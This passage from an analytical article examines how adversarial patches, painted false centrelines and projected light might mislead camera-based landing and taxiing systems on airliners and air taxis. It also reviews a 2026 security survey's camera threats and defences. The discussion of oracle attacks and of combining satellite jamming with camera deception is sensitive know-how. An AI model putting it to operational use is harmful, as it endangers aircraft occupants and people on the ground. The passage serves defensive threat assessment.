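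Another argument is that a pattern small enough to lay quickly is too small for the camera to resolve. The geometry supports this for detailed patches during a landing. Security researchers can reply that a false line or a covered threshold needs no fine detail, but the attacker would have to move and place tens of metres of material for either one. That much material is harder to hide, which makes access control more effective.

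Sceptics can also point out that a pattern's appearance changes as the aircraft approaches. An attacker can try to overcome this by computing the pattern for many views at once. This worked in the stop-sign trials, but those trials included no viewing angle close to 3 degrees.

Even a short exposure could cause a go-around, because a consistent error may need only two or three seconds to pass through a simple filter. The short exposure is a stronger objection to the claim that an attack could steer the aircraft off the runway, since the aircraft would have little time to drift that far.

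Size, changing view and short exposure all depend on distance, so these arguments are much weaker for a taxiing aircraft.

Manufacturers may also count on attackers not knowing the network. Redman and colleagues accept that an attacker with inside knowledge is probably more dangerous, so they urge care with open-source software and with knowledge of training data and methods. But once a product is on sale, an attacker might buy one and test pictures on it on a workbench, which is an oracle attack in EASA's terms. In trials on unfamiliar networks, the umbrella attack worked on commercial drones, but the stop-sign patterns lost much of their effect outdoors. An attacker who paints a false centreline may not need to know anything about the network.

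The last argument is that other sensors and the pilots would catch the error. Pilots in the simulator study by Smith and colleagues did catch a false glide path. Security researchers can reply that cameras are most attractive where some of these safeguards are missing, for example at remote airfields or when the pilot is incapacitated. An engineer who relies on this argument should be able to name the aircraft's other sensors and explain what happens when they disagree with the camera.

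### A threat list for air taxis

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists camera attacks among the threats to small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. The team comes from six American universities and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. One of the twelve rows in the survey's summary table covers cameras, and most of the others cover radio links, software and data.

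The camera row lists "optical deception" and adversarial patches that hide aircraft, alongside glare, bad weather and image noise. Such a patch threatens a system that looks for other traffic, like the one Cima and colleagues studied, more than a system that looks for a runway. "Optical deception" could include projected light. The threat table gives no working distances or success rates, so to judge how realistic an entry is, readers have to look up the experiment behind it and check what kind of vehicle carried the camera.

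The defences in the same row are easier to assess. One compares the camera's picture with shapes detected by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. This might expose an obstacle printed on a flat sheet, but it would be less useful against a false taxiway line, because real lines are flat too. Another defence, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the network's answer changes. This works better against a compact patch than against a line that runs through most of the picture.

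Ghazanfari and colleagues' survey also lists vision-based navigation as one defence against jammed or false satellite signals. An attacker who jams those signals may make the aircraft depend more on its camera. This weakens the argument that other sensors would catch a camera error, although the attacker would have to carry out two attacks at once.

Distance and viewing angle would also protect air taxis less than they protect airliners. Air taxis are meant to land on small pads in cities, often descending almost vertically. A camera pointing straight down would record a pattern on the pad at close range and without foreshortening, as with the rooftop signs in the drone tests. Staff could easily inspect such a small pad, but perhaps not the neighbouring roofs, which may belong to other people. So even if an engineer is right that a patch is too distant and foreshortened to affect an airliner's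 landing, the same may not be true for an air taxi.
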